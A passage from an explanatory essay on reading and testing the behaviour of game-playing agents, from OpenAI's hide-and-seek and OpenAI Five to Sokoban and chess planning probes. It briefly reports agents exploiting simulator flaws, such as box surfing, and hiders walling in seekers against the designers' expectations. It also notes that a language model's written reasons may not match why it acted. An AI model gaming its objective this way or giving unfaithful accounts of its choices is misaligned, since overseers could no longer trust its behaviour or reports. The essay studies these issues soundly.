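OpenAI acknowledged in its blog post that hide-and-seek training did not drastically improve performance or learning speed. The shelter result is the most surprising, because these agents had built forts in millions of games and learned to build the shelter no faster than a network that had never played. The two tasks are less alike than they look to a person. A hider usually builds a fort around itself, against walls if it can, and its reward depends on staying out of sight. In the test, it had to enclose an object while standing outside, and no seeker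 was looking for it.

### Agents from each phase

The names of the six phases suggest that each phase builds on the one before. If each phase added a general skill, agents from later phases should do better on the tasks that need that skill. Baker and colleagues checked this by running the tests on agents saved during each phase.

Only some of the test results fit the idea that agents become more skilled with each phase. In the lock-and-return task, an agent has to lock a box and then go back to where it started. Agents from phase six did 20% better on this task than agents from phase one, and the researchers concluded that memory improved with training. That is plausible, since the agent has to remember its starting point. But by phase six the hiders were locking every box they could, so practice at locking may also have contributed. A version in which the agent only had to touch the box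 would help show how much of the improvement came from memory.

In object counting, agents from phase one did best, and later agents lost that advantage. A network's memory is limited, and training does nothing to preserve information that doesn't help the agent win. Later training may have replaced information about moving boxes with information more useful for the game. Among the curiosity-trained agents, too, the more skilled ones did worse at counting. An agent's score on this test may therefore fall even as it gets better at using objects.

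The results on the two construction tasks are the hardest to reconcile with the ladder of phases. Performance hardly depended on the phase an agent came from, and agents from phase one, which had not yet learned to use boxes or ramps in the game, did about as well as agents that had gone through fort building, ramp defence and surf defence. A spectator who had seen all six phases would surely have expected the later agents to do better.

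The phases can still be right as a history of the game. "Fort building" describes a way of beating the seekers of that time in that arena, but the tests give little reason to think it also names an ability the agents could use elsewhere. Quanta Magazine quotes Marc Toussaint, a computer scientist at the University of Stuttgart, asking whether such work aims to train agents for one particular niche or to reproduce the ability of humans and other animals to deal with situations they have never met. On this evidence, the hide-and-seek agents were much closer to the first.

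### Entangled skills

Baker and colleagues replied that the agents had learned skills, but that these were "entangled" and hard to reuse. A network may have learned to push a box towards a gap in a wall while the seekers are frozen and a teammate is nearby. The same parameters would encode both the pushing and these conditions, since the network has no separate module for pushing a box to a chosen place. If a few of these conditions change, the behaviour may not appear. Further training then has to separate the useful part from the rest, which can take as long as learning it from scratch.

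The researchers also conjectured that the agents succeeded on three of the tests by reusing features, meaning ways of representing the scene, such as where the walls are. Doing better on the other two would have required reusing whole skills, which is harder. This would explain why agents from phase one did so well at construction, since they too had learned to represent boxes and walls.

The explanation is reasonable, but the researchers proposed it after the results were in and did not measure entanglement separately. The construction tasks may also have been so easy to learn from scratch that earlier training had little to add. Or the agents may have had no general building skill to entangle, only many habits that together produced forts. OpenAI's post says that "from viewing its behavior, we know" that the agent has the latent skill to build a shelter. But viewing shows only that it builds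 shelters in the game, which all three explanations predict.

Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by changing the game into the shelter task in small steps. The first step might keep the arena and the seekers but reward the agent for hiding a cylinder instead of itself, and the next might remove the seekers. If the agent stopped building when the seekers were removed, its building probably depended on them. If it kept building through the last step, it had something close to a general skill, and the original test had changed too much at once to reveal it.

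The researchers expected more varied environments to produce skills that transfer better, because agents would have to use those skills in more contexts. Their tests, which OpenAI released publicly, could be used to check this.

### Curiosity and behaviour that people can read

The curiosity-trained agents were also used to compare how behaviour looked. The simplest way to train for curiosity is to count how often an agent has been in each state and give it more reward for reaching rarely visited ones. A common version makes the reward proportional to 1/√*N*, where *N* is the number of visits, so the hundredth visit earns a tenth as much as the first.

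The results depended heavily on what counted as a state. When a state was only the boxes' positions on the floor, the agents moved around and pushed boxes a lot. When the researchers added rotation and speed, or everything the agent could observe, box movement fell sharply, because there were so many possible states that an agent could find new ones without touching a box. Random network distillation, a curiosity method designed for such complicated observations, did only slightly better. It trains one network to predict the output of another with fixed random parameters, and rewards the agent where the prediction is poor, which tends to happen in unfamiliar situations.

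OpenAI concluded that hide-and-seek produced "far more human interpretable behaviors", such as building shelters, while the curiosity-driven agents moved objects in a "seemingly undirected" way. It expected competition to be the better source of "human-relevant skills" as environments grew. The measurements of movement support part of this, because they show that the curiosity method relied more on people to choose which parts of the world mattered. But the researchers judged interpretability from their impression of the recordings, and nobody measured it.

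That impression depends on what the viewer knows. Most people have played hide-and-seek, so they know a hider's goal before the recording starts. A curiosity-driven agent also has an objective, but the viewer can't see the visit counts and so can't tell which positions are new to it. The agent may seem undirected mainly because the viewer lacks this information. If the recording marked the new positions on the floor, the same wandering might look quite purposeful.

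*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of cases in which AI systems surprised their developers, reports that the hide-and-seek designers wanted strategies like those a human might try, not ones that exploited flaws in the physics. To stop hiders from running away forever, they added outer walls as well as the penalty for leaving. The final behaviour therefore looked familiar partly because people had ruled out unfamiliar options. The agents still found some, such as box surfing, which a child would be unlikely to try.

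Other evidence suggests that curiosity doesn't always lead away from human play. Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020), in *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*, compared recordings of agents and humans in three Atari games and Minecraft. They shrank every image to a grid of 8 by 8 squares with four levels of brightness and listed the different images that each player had encountered. Their measure of similarity was

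*S* = (images seen by both) / (images seen by either)

Human similarity is 1 if the agent and the humans encountered exactly the same images and 0 if they had none in common. Across 26 pairs of agent and game, it correlated more strongly with input entropy (0.89) and with an estimate of how much the agent had learned about how the game works (0.79) than with the score in the game (0.67). Input entropy is high when an agent sees many different images about equally often, so agents with more varied experience tended to overlap more with humans.

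Matusch and colleagues used single-player games, so they did not compare curiosity with competition. Their measure also ignores the order of events, so an agent could reach every place that humans reach while moving in a way that nobody could understand. An agent that sees more images also has more chances to match a human's. Still, a similar calculation would be better than relying on an impression. Researchers could record people playing hide-and-seek in the same simulator and check whether the agents trained by curiosity or by competition arranged boxes more like the people did.

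### Guarding food

Baker and colleagues knew their agents better than anyone by the time they tried other versions of the game. In one of three versions with food, hiders had to protect the food from the seekers. The hiders pushed the seekers into a corner and walled them in, though the researchers had expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food.

The strategy is easy to understand in hindsight. The outer walls already close two sides of a corner, so shutting the seekers in may take fewer boxes than surrounding the food. It also works wherever the food is. The researchers had seen hiders push things around and build walls many times, but they still predicted the wrong combination of these behaviors, though they knew enough to explain the right one at once.

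The mistake may have come from thinking about the game as people play it. A well-behaved human team might build a fort around the food, and it wouldn't need a rule against shoving the other players into a corner, because that would break the spirit of hide-and-seek. Dharna and colleagues observe that designers often assume a program will approach a task roughly as a human would, and so leave such rules out of the environment. However, one wrong guess is little evidence about how predictable the agents were in general, and the researchers did not set out to track how often they predicted correctly. Writing down a forecast for every new version would have measured their understanding of the agents much better than explaining recordings could.

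### Changing the agents to find causes

A few weeks after OpenAI's announcement, researchers at Columbia University published an experiment to find out why a hider adopts one strategy and not another. In *Visual Hide and Seek*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2019) trained a single hider to avoid a seeker in a square arena with obstacles. The hider saw only a first-person image. It received 0.001 points for each step it survived and lost 1 point when the seeker caught it. The seeker did not learn but followed a script, moving towards the hider when the hider was in view, then to the place where it had last seen the hider, and then around a fixed list of points.

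The researchers changed the hider's speed, the seeker's script, the map or the reward, then trained new hiders from scratch, and the strategies changed too. The standard hider turned away from the seeker and ran. A slower hider more often stayed where it had an obstacle in front of it and neither agent could see the other. A faster hider approached the seeker to watch it and fled when the seeker came too close. When a faster hider was also rewarded for staying unseen, it followed the seeker from behind.

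Because the researchers changed these conditions themselves, they could say more about causes than someone comparing clips. The two faster hiders differed only in the reward for staying unseen, so that reward probably explains why one of them kept behind the seeker. Speed is a less certain explanation for the slower hider's use of obstacles, because that hider had not learned to hide well. It survived for only 73 steps on average, though it may have been learning, since an untrained hider averaged 46.

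Chen and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on each hider's internal features to predict whether the seeker could see that hider. They ran the same test on untrained networks. This comparison matters because even a random network preserves a lot of information from the image.

| Hider | Average steps survived | Classifier accuracy after training | Classifier accuracy before training |
|---|---|---|---|
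| Standard | 500 | 75% | 64% |
| Faster | 526 | 78% | 60% |
| Faster, rewarded for staying unseen | 406 | 63% | 60% |
| Rewarded for staying unseen | 236 | 95% | 66% |
| Facing an unpredictable seeker | 277 | 95% | 65% |
| Facing an unpredictable seeker on random maps | 291 | 95% | 71% |
| Slower | 73 | 81% | 69% |

The hiders that survived longest did not have the most informative features. Chen and colleagues concluded that there is a "sweet spot" in which a moderate weakness forces an agent to learn more about its surroundings, while a strong agent can rely on quick reactions. The figures support the warning that success in a game is a poor guide to what a network represents, but they are weaker support for the sweet spot, which rests on a curve through seven points. The three hiders at 95% were no slower than the standard one. Two faced a less predictable game, and one earned its reward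 partly by staying unseen, so it had a direct reason to represent whether the seeker could see it. Chen and colleagues also say the standard hider was as fast as the seeker, but in their settings it was a third faster.

The experiment is also relevant to OpenAI's claim about competition. The hider learned to follow its pursuer from behind, and this behaviour is as easy to interpret as building a fort, even though the pursuer followed a fixed script. Perhaps viewers can interpret such behaviour mainly because they recognise the goal of the game, whether or not both sides are learning.

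### Agents that write notes

In October 2026, *AgentGarten* studied hide-and-seek again, using agents that could leave a written account of what they were doing. The agents used GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model already trained on a huge amount of text. One hider prepared the arena and then handed it over to one seeker. Both saw only first-person images that a neural network generated from the simulator's geometry, and both acted by writing short Python programs. After each round of five games, each side reviewed its own programs and images and added lessons to a "playbook", a collection of short files that it could read in the next round.

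The playbooks began empty. The hiders had built a shelter from panels by round 4, within 20 games, and the seekers had used a ramp to cross a wall by round 10, within 50 games. According to the report on the experiment, these counts shouldn't be treated as a measure of learning efficiency, because the 2019 agents started with random parameters and the new ones already knew about objects and tools. The new agents may also have known about the 2019 experiment, which news sites and blogs had described many times. If so, their use of shelters and ramps doesn't show that the game naturally leads to those strategies.

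The new agents left observers much more to examine. In one game, a seeker jumped from a ramp, fell short, moved the ramp closer to the wall and tried again. An observer could read the program the seeker wrote for each attempt and the lesson it recorded after the round. If the 2019 agents had done the same thing, an observer could only have guessed whether the second attempt was a correction or another of the many things the policy might have done. In the procedure the researchers describe, an agent's notes cover what it tried, what it observed, what it still doubts and what to test next. The notes on what to test next are particularly useful because an observer can compare them with what the agent does in the following round.

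The notes also make some experiments easier. To test whether a lesson about ramps affects a seeker's play, researchers could delete the lesson's file and rerun the same layout, whereas the 2019 team would have had to alter a network whose parameters had no labels. *AgentGarten* reports no such test or win rates for hide-and-seek. It illustrates the agents' play with three selected moments from one run.

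A written reason can also be wrong. The model learned to write from human text, so it can produce a sensible explanation for a move even if that explanation had nothing to do with its choice. In another of the simulated worlds, agents that had to keep a dog engaged had instructions to treat an inherited playbook as "another attempt's claims, not ground truth". Having notes did not guarantee better play either. In a task with a wheel loader, the agent scored 30 points in the first round. It then received that round's playbook and scored none in the second, followed by 30 in the third and 90.9 in the fourth. With one attempt per round, the drop may have been bad luck, but someone who read only the notes might not have predicted it.

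## December 2019 onwards: reading plans from OpenAI Five's memory

The message that put OpenAI Five's chance of beating OG above 95% summed up a whole game in one number. In December 2019, Raiman and colleagues described how they obtained more specific forecasts from OpenAI Five's memory, such as which tower a hero would help to destroy and where on the map the hero would be within a minute. They wanted to know whether a hero attacking a tower had planned to destroy it or was only dealing damage while it had the chance, which observers can't tell from replays.

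### From memory to forecast

The researchers trained small networks, called decoders, to make predictions from one hero's hidden state. For each enemy building, a decoder predicted whether that hero would soon help destroy it. Other decoders predicted which buildings the hero's own team would lose, which parts of the map the hero would reach, and how much reward it would gain from kills or lose by dying.

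A decoder learns by comparing its forecast with the right answer, called the label. Earlier researchers had mostly used such tools to read the current state of a game from a network, so the label was available at once. Here the right answer lay in the future, and the researchers also wanted it to reflect how soon the event would happen. They defined the label at step *t* as

*y*ₜ = max(γ*y*ₜ₊₁, *x*ₜ)

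where *x*ₜ is 1 if the event happens on the next frame and 0 otherwise, and γ is 1 − 1/900. The label is 1 just before a tower falls and slightly lower at each earlier step. OpenAI Five took 7.5 steps a second, so a tower that will fall in 60 seconds is 450 steps away and has a label of

(1 − 1/900)⁴⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61

The label is 0.78 when the event is 30 seconds away and 0.47 when it is 90 seconds away. For kills and deaths, the researchers used a sum, *y*ₜ = γ*y*ₜ₊₁ + *x*ₜ, so that two kills in the near future count for more than one.

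The way OpenAI Five trained made these labels hard to obtain. The training system processed each game in slices of 256 steps, or about 34 seconds, before the game had finished. If a tower falls 60 seconds after a slice begins, the slice ends too early to show it. The researchers therefore calculated the label from the decoder's own forecast at the end of the slice. The tower is 26 seconds from falling at that point, so a good decoder would return about 0.81. Counting back 256 steps multiplies this by 0.75, which again gives 0.61. At first these forecasts are poor, and so are the labels that depend on them. But the decoder can learn from the slices in which towers do fall, and its better forecasts then improve the labels for earlier slices.

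The forecasts are harder to interpret than percentages because they mix how likely an event is with how soon it will happen. A value of 0.30 could mean a tower is certain to fall in 144 seconds, or that it has an even chance of falling in 60 seconds. Berner and colleagues warn readers not to treat these values as probabilities. They also explain that training the building decoders left the rest of the network unchanged. So the decoders could only find information the network already contained.

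### How early the forecasts came

Raiman and colleagues tested the decoders on 1,000 self-play games. They turned each forecast into a yes or no with a threshold they had chosen using 4,000 other games. They then measured recall, the share of actual events that the decoders predicted, and the F1 score, which combines recall with the share of predictions that came true.

Predictions of a hero's own attacks on buildings reached their highest accuracy by version 10,000 of the network. Predictions of the enemy's attacks kept improving until version 56,000, the end of training. These versions probably belonged to Rerun, since Berner and colleagues use the same version numbers for it. Rerun passed version 10,000 within its first two weeks, when it was still much weaker than its final version. The decoders therefore predicted a fairly weak agent's own attacks about as well as a strong one's, perhaps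 because the weak agent attacked in a predictable way. This suggests that the scores are a poor measure of how well an agent plans.

Longer training made the correct forecasts come earlier. Raiman and colleagues concluded from these results and the games against OG that OpenAI Five planned 30 to 90 seconds ahead.

That range depends partly on how the researchers set up the measurement. With a threshold of 0.5, even a perfect decoder could not flag an attack that was certain to happen more than 83 seconds in advance, because the label would still be below that. The researchers also plotted the earliest correct forecast of each event. If a forecast appeared 90 seconds before an attack, vanished, and came back 20 seconds before it, the plot would presumably show 90. The range reasonably describes when the decoders gave useful warnings, but it doesn't show how far ahead the network itself looked.

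### Towers that fell and towers that heroes left

For the games against OG, the researchers drew the forecasts on the map. Red lines ran from each hero to the buildings it would attack within 60 seconds, and green lines to the places it would reach in that time.

In the first game, the decoders predicted that OpenAI Five would attack OG's towers in the middle of the map. Fifty-five seconds later, OpenAI Five was about to destroy them. By then the decoders also predicted attacks on towers inside OG's base, which OpenAI Five attacked after another 29 seconds. In the second game, the decoders predicted an attack on a tower at the top of the map. OpenAI Five's heroes had reached it 27 seconds later, and the decoders now also predicted an attack on a tower on the left side of OG's base. After another 36 seconds, an OG hero came to defend that tower, and the decoders stopped predicting that the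 attack would continue.

Berner and colleagues describe two more cases from the first game. Gyrocopter and Crystal Maiden attacked the outermost tower in the bottom lane, and the forecasts that they would help destroy it rose. OG's heroes chased them away, and the forecasts fell to zero. OpenAI Five's creeps destroyed the tower half a minute later anyway. The decoder predicted whether a particular hero would take part, not whether the tower would fall, so its forecasts were not mistaken. Berner and colleagues are right to hedge when they write that the two heroes "plan perhaps to kill it".

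Later all five heroes attacked the second tower in the middle lane. Just before it fell, a few OG heroes arrived to save it, and most of OpenAI Five's heroes chased them a fair distance away. The forecasts for those heroes dropped. The chase could have been part of a sensible plan if the tower was about to fall without their help, even though at first sight the team seems to be taking whatever opportunity is nearest. With full team spirit, the heroes lost no reward by leaving the last hit to others.

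The forecasts of kills and deaths helped viewers tell an attack from an escape. In one series of images, the forecast of a hero's death rose sharply as several enemies pursued it, then declined when the hero narrowly escaped. In another, the forecast of a kill rose as two heroes closed in on an enemy. Raiman and colleagues combined these forecasts with the predicted movements to judge whether an action was offensive, defensive or neither, and called the result a fight-or-flight predictor.

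These readings are most useful when a movement is ambiguous, for instance when a hero walking away from an enemy might be either retreating or going round to attack from behind. They are less informative about why the hero moved. A commentator who sees a wounded hero with three enemies behind it will also expect it to run and to die. The researchers selected the examples, which therefore give little idea of how often the lines on the map were wrong, though Raiman and colleagues acknowledge that they sometimes were.

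### Which things the network treated as similar

Raiman and colleagues also looked for knowledge in the network's parameters. The network represented each hero, item, ability and action by a list of numbers called an embedding, which training adjusted. If two items do much the same job, their embeddings may become alike. The researchers measured this with cosine similarity, which for two embeddings **a** and **b** is

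**a** · **b** / (|**a**| |**b**|)

It is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated.

They listed pairs that they knew to be similar in Dota 2, including actions that use items with similar functions. At the start of training, the embeddings in these pairs were no more alike than those in any other pair. Their similarity had clearly increased by about version 5,000 and levelled off around version 30,000. The average similarity over all pairs stayed near 0.03, so the embeddings had not all become more alike.

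This is good evidence that training captured some similarities that players recognise. But because the researchers chose the pairs beforehand, the result can't reveal similarities that players don't recognise, or pairs that the network treated as alike for no good reason. Listing the most similar pairs among all the embeddings would have revealed more. The researchers could then have mixed those pairs with random ones and asked Dota players, without telling them which were which, to pick out the pairs that belonged together.

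The researchers had looked at embeddings because OpenAI Five coped well with changes to the game, and they suspected it had learned some general idea of how the game worked. Similar embeddings could help it cope with changes, since what the network learned about one item would partly carry over to another, but the measurements don't show that they did.

### Whether a forecast is a plan

The decoders showed that something in the hidden state helped to predict attacks, and Raiman and colleagues took this as evidence that the network had planned them. But the hidden state also reflects what the hero has just observed, including where everyone is, how healthy they are and which towers are damaged. A decoder with several layers could learn from this that five healthy heroes near a damaged tower usually destroy it. The decoder would then be making the forecast, as a commentator does, and the network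 might hold none.

The researchers' own results show that this kind of forecasting was possible. The decoders also predicted which buildings the enemy would destroy. A hero does not plan the enemy's attacks, so its hidden state must have contained enough information about the situation for the decoders to predict them. The decoders may have predicted attacks by the hero's own team in the same way.

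Training a second set of decoders on the raw observations would have helped to separate the two explanations. If those decoders had done just as well, there would be no reason to think the memory held a plan. Raiman and colleagues report no such comparison, but *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (2026), a study of a network that draws chess moves as images, does. Its decoders predicted the opponent's reply and the player's next move better from the network's internal numbers than from a description of the board, even when that description included the correct first move.

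The way OpenAI Five learned is another reason for caution. Raiman and colleagues note that training traced the effects of the network's memory back over only 16 steps, or 2.1 seconds, so it gave the network no direct credit for storing something that would become useful a minute later. A longer plan could still persist if the network renewed it at every step. But even without a stored plan, a hero could keep walking towards a tower if each new observation made that tower look like the best target.

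Even if the hidden state did contain a forecast, the network may not have used it to choose actions. All the evidence from OpenAI Five's decoders is correlational, meaning it shows that an internal quantity rises and falls with the thing it is supposed to represent. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a study of chess-playing language models, distinguishes this from causal evidence, which requires changing only that quantity and seeing the output change as predicted.

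For a causal test, researchers would have to change the hidden states to lower the forecast for one tower, then check whether the heroes went somewhere else. They would have to let the game continue after the change because, as *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) points out, one altered action changes the history that all later decisions depend on. They would also have to repeat each game many times, since OpenAI Five chose its actions partly at random. Nobody seems to have published such a test on OpenAI Five, but researchers have done similar experiments on other agents.

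### Agents that have to use readable concepts

One approach is to build the network so that people can read and change the information it uses to choose actions. In *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues (2023) trained teams of agents to defend a goal in a game of tag. In one version, the network first estimated a list of named concepts, such as the attackers' strategy and which attacker to chase, and then chose its action from those estimates alone.

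The researchers could therefore overwrite an estimate and watch the result. When they set the strategy to "left" or "right", the defending team moved to that side. When they changed an estimate to indicate that an opponent was in range, the agents tried to tag much more often. Corrections had an especially large effect on physical robots, where the network's estimates were often wrong. The concept-based team won 25% of its games there on its own and 95% when the researchers supplied the correct concepts, though they tested it in only 20 games.

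*Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (Grupen, 2023), a doctoral thesis, uses the same idea to distinguish teamwork from two agents working side by side. The agents cooked tomato soup in a shared kitchen. In one trained pair, one agent fetched tomatoes while the other carried dishes and delivered the soup. In another, each agent cooked on its own side. Both pairs finished the job, so an observer could not have told them apart by that alone. When Grupen removed each agent's information about its partner, the first pair's reward collapsed, while the second pair's did not fall.

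Grupen then removed the concepts one at a time. The only information about a partner that mattered was which way it was facing, although the coordinating agents looked as if they were keeping track of each other's work. To check that the agents had not failed just because the input was unfamiliar, Grupen substituted directions that occurred in normal play, and the result was the same. A similar experiment could show whether the hiders in OpenAI's game really divided their work.

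These methods produce clear explanations partly because of how the researchers designed the networks. If an agent can act only on a list of named concepts, those concepts are bound to influence its actions, and anything missing from the list can't appear in the explanation. OpenAI Five had no such list, and nobody knew in advance what its memory represented.

### Changing an agent's route

The clearest causal evidence about planning comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which an agent pushes boxes onto targets. The agent can't pull, so a careless push may make the puzzle impossible to solve. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent that was trained by reinforcement learning and, like OpenAI Five, had a recurrent network and no built-in search. By the paper's definition, an agent plans if it forms possible sequences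 of actions, evaluates their predicted consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts.

The researchers trained a decoder to predict from the agent's memory, for each square of the board, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it. A second decoder predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The smallest decoders had only 160 parameters, so they could do little calculation themselves, and decoders given the raw board instead of the agent's memory did far worse. When the predictions were drawn as arrows, they usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The predictions became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait for five steps before moving, as one would expect if the agent was using the time to improve its plan.

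The researchers then built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. To get the agent to take the long route, they added numbers to its memory that the decoder associated with never entering the squares on the short route. At the start of the long route, they added the numbers for moving in that direction. As a control, they did the same with numbers from random decoders.

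| Change to the last layer of the agent's memory | Success with trained decoders | Success with random decoders |
|---|---|---|
| Walk the long way round | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| Push a box the long way round | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The agent followed the new route for the rest of the level, so the researchers had changed more than its next move. This shows that the routes in its memory influenced what it did. The evidence that it evaluated its plans is weaker, because it comes mainly from examples where the agent appeared to replace a bad route with a better one.

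Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of how a similar Sokoban agent built its plans. Its memory consisted of 96 grids of numbers, or channels, each laid out like the board, and they found that 59 of them stored future moves. A high number on a square in a "right" channel, for example, meant that the agent would push a box to the right from that square.

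They tested this by erasing what chosen channels had carried over from the previous step, while leaving the agent free to work things out again from the current board. Erasing the 59 plan channels cut the share of puzzles it solved by 57.6%, and erasing the other 37 cut it by 10.5%. Erasing only 37 of the plan channels, chosen at random to match the size of the other group, still cut it by 41.3%. So the agent relied on a stored plan and was not just choosing the same route afresh at every step. The same kind of experiment on OpenAI Five could have shown whether a hero would still head for a tower after losing its memory of the past minute.

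Taufeeque and colleagues also traced the connections that built the plans. Routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a route ran into an obstacle, negative numbers spread back along it and erased the last few steps, which allowed another route to develop. The agent had trained only on 10 by 10 boards, but it solved a 40 by 40 level after the researchers made the route-extending connections 1.4 times as strong. Producing new behaviour in this way is stronger evidence for their explanation than fitting old recordings would be.

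The Sokoban studies make it more plausible that OpenAI Five planned, because they show that training can produce a planner without anyone building one in. But they don't confirm it, because the Sokoban networks were much smaller, and their agent worked alone, saw the whole board and faced no surprises. Researchers could also use the layout of the Sokoban networks' memory to find plans about a particular square, while OpenAI Five's 4,096 memory units had no such layout. Bush and colleagues left open whether agents in general can learn to plan in other kinds of environment.

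### Plans that lose out

Evidence from chess networks is closer to competitive self-play. Jenner and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied Leela Chess Zero, whose network can choose strong moves without the search program it normally uses. They replaced the network's internal numbers for the square where the player's second move would land with numbers from a slightly different position. On average, this lowered the odds of the correct first move by enough to reduce a 50% probability to 13%. Making the same change at most other squares had far less effect. The network was therefore using information about a later move to choose the present one. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the network could process information up to seven moves ahead, though this varied greatly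 with the position.

A network can also find a good plan and then not follow it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read out the move that Leela's network would have chosen at each layer. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, the right move appeared in the middle of the network and disappeared before the end. The network still contained information about the correct continuation, and changing that information affected the odds of the correct move. But the later layers favoured safer moves, often in puzzles whose solution required a sacrifice. When the researchers counteracted this preference, the network solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

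This complicates any attempt to predict a hero's actions from its memory. When OpenAI Five's heroes ran after OG's players, they may still have had a plan to destroy the middle tower, but another tendency may have outweighed it. If so, a decoder trained to predict a hero's actions would reflect only the outcome of that conflict, and the falling forecast would not mean that the plan had gone. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found a related gap in language models, whose internal beliefs about a game only weakly influenced their moves.

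AI agents can now do some of this research. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a group of them the Sokoban agent and the question Bush and colleagues had asked, but not the answers or web access. Over three runs, the group recovered an average of 75.8% of the original findings. It was better at reading future moves from the Sokoban agent's memory than at changing them to control the agent, and it did not discover that the agent planned from both ends of a route.
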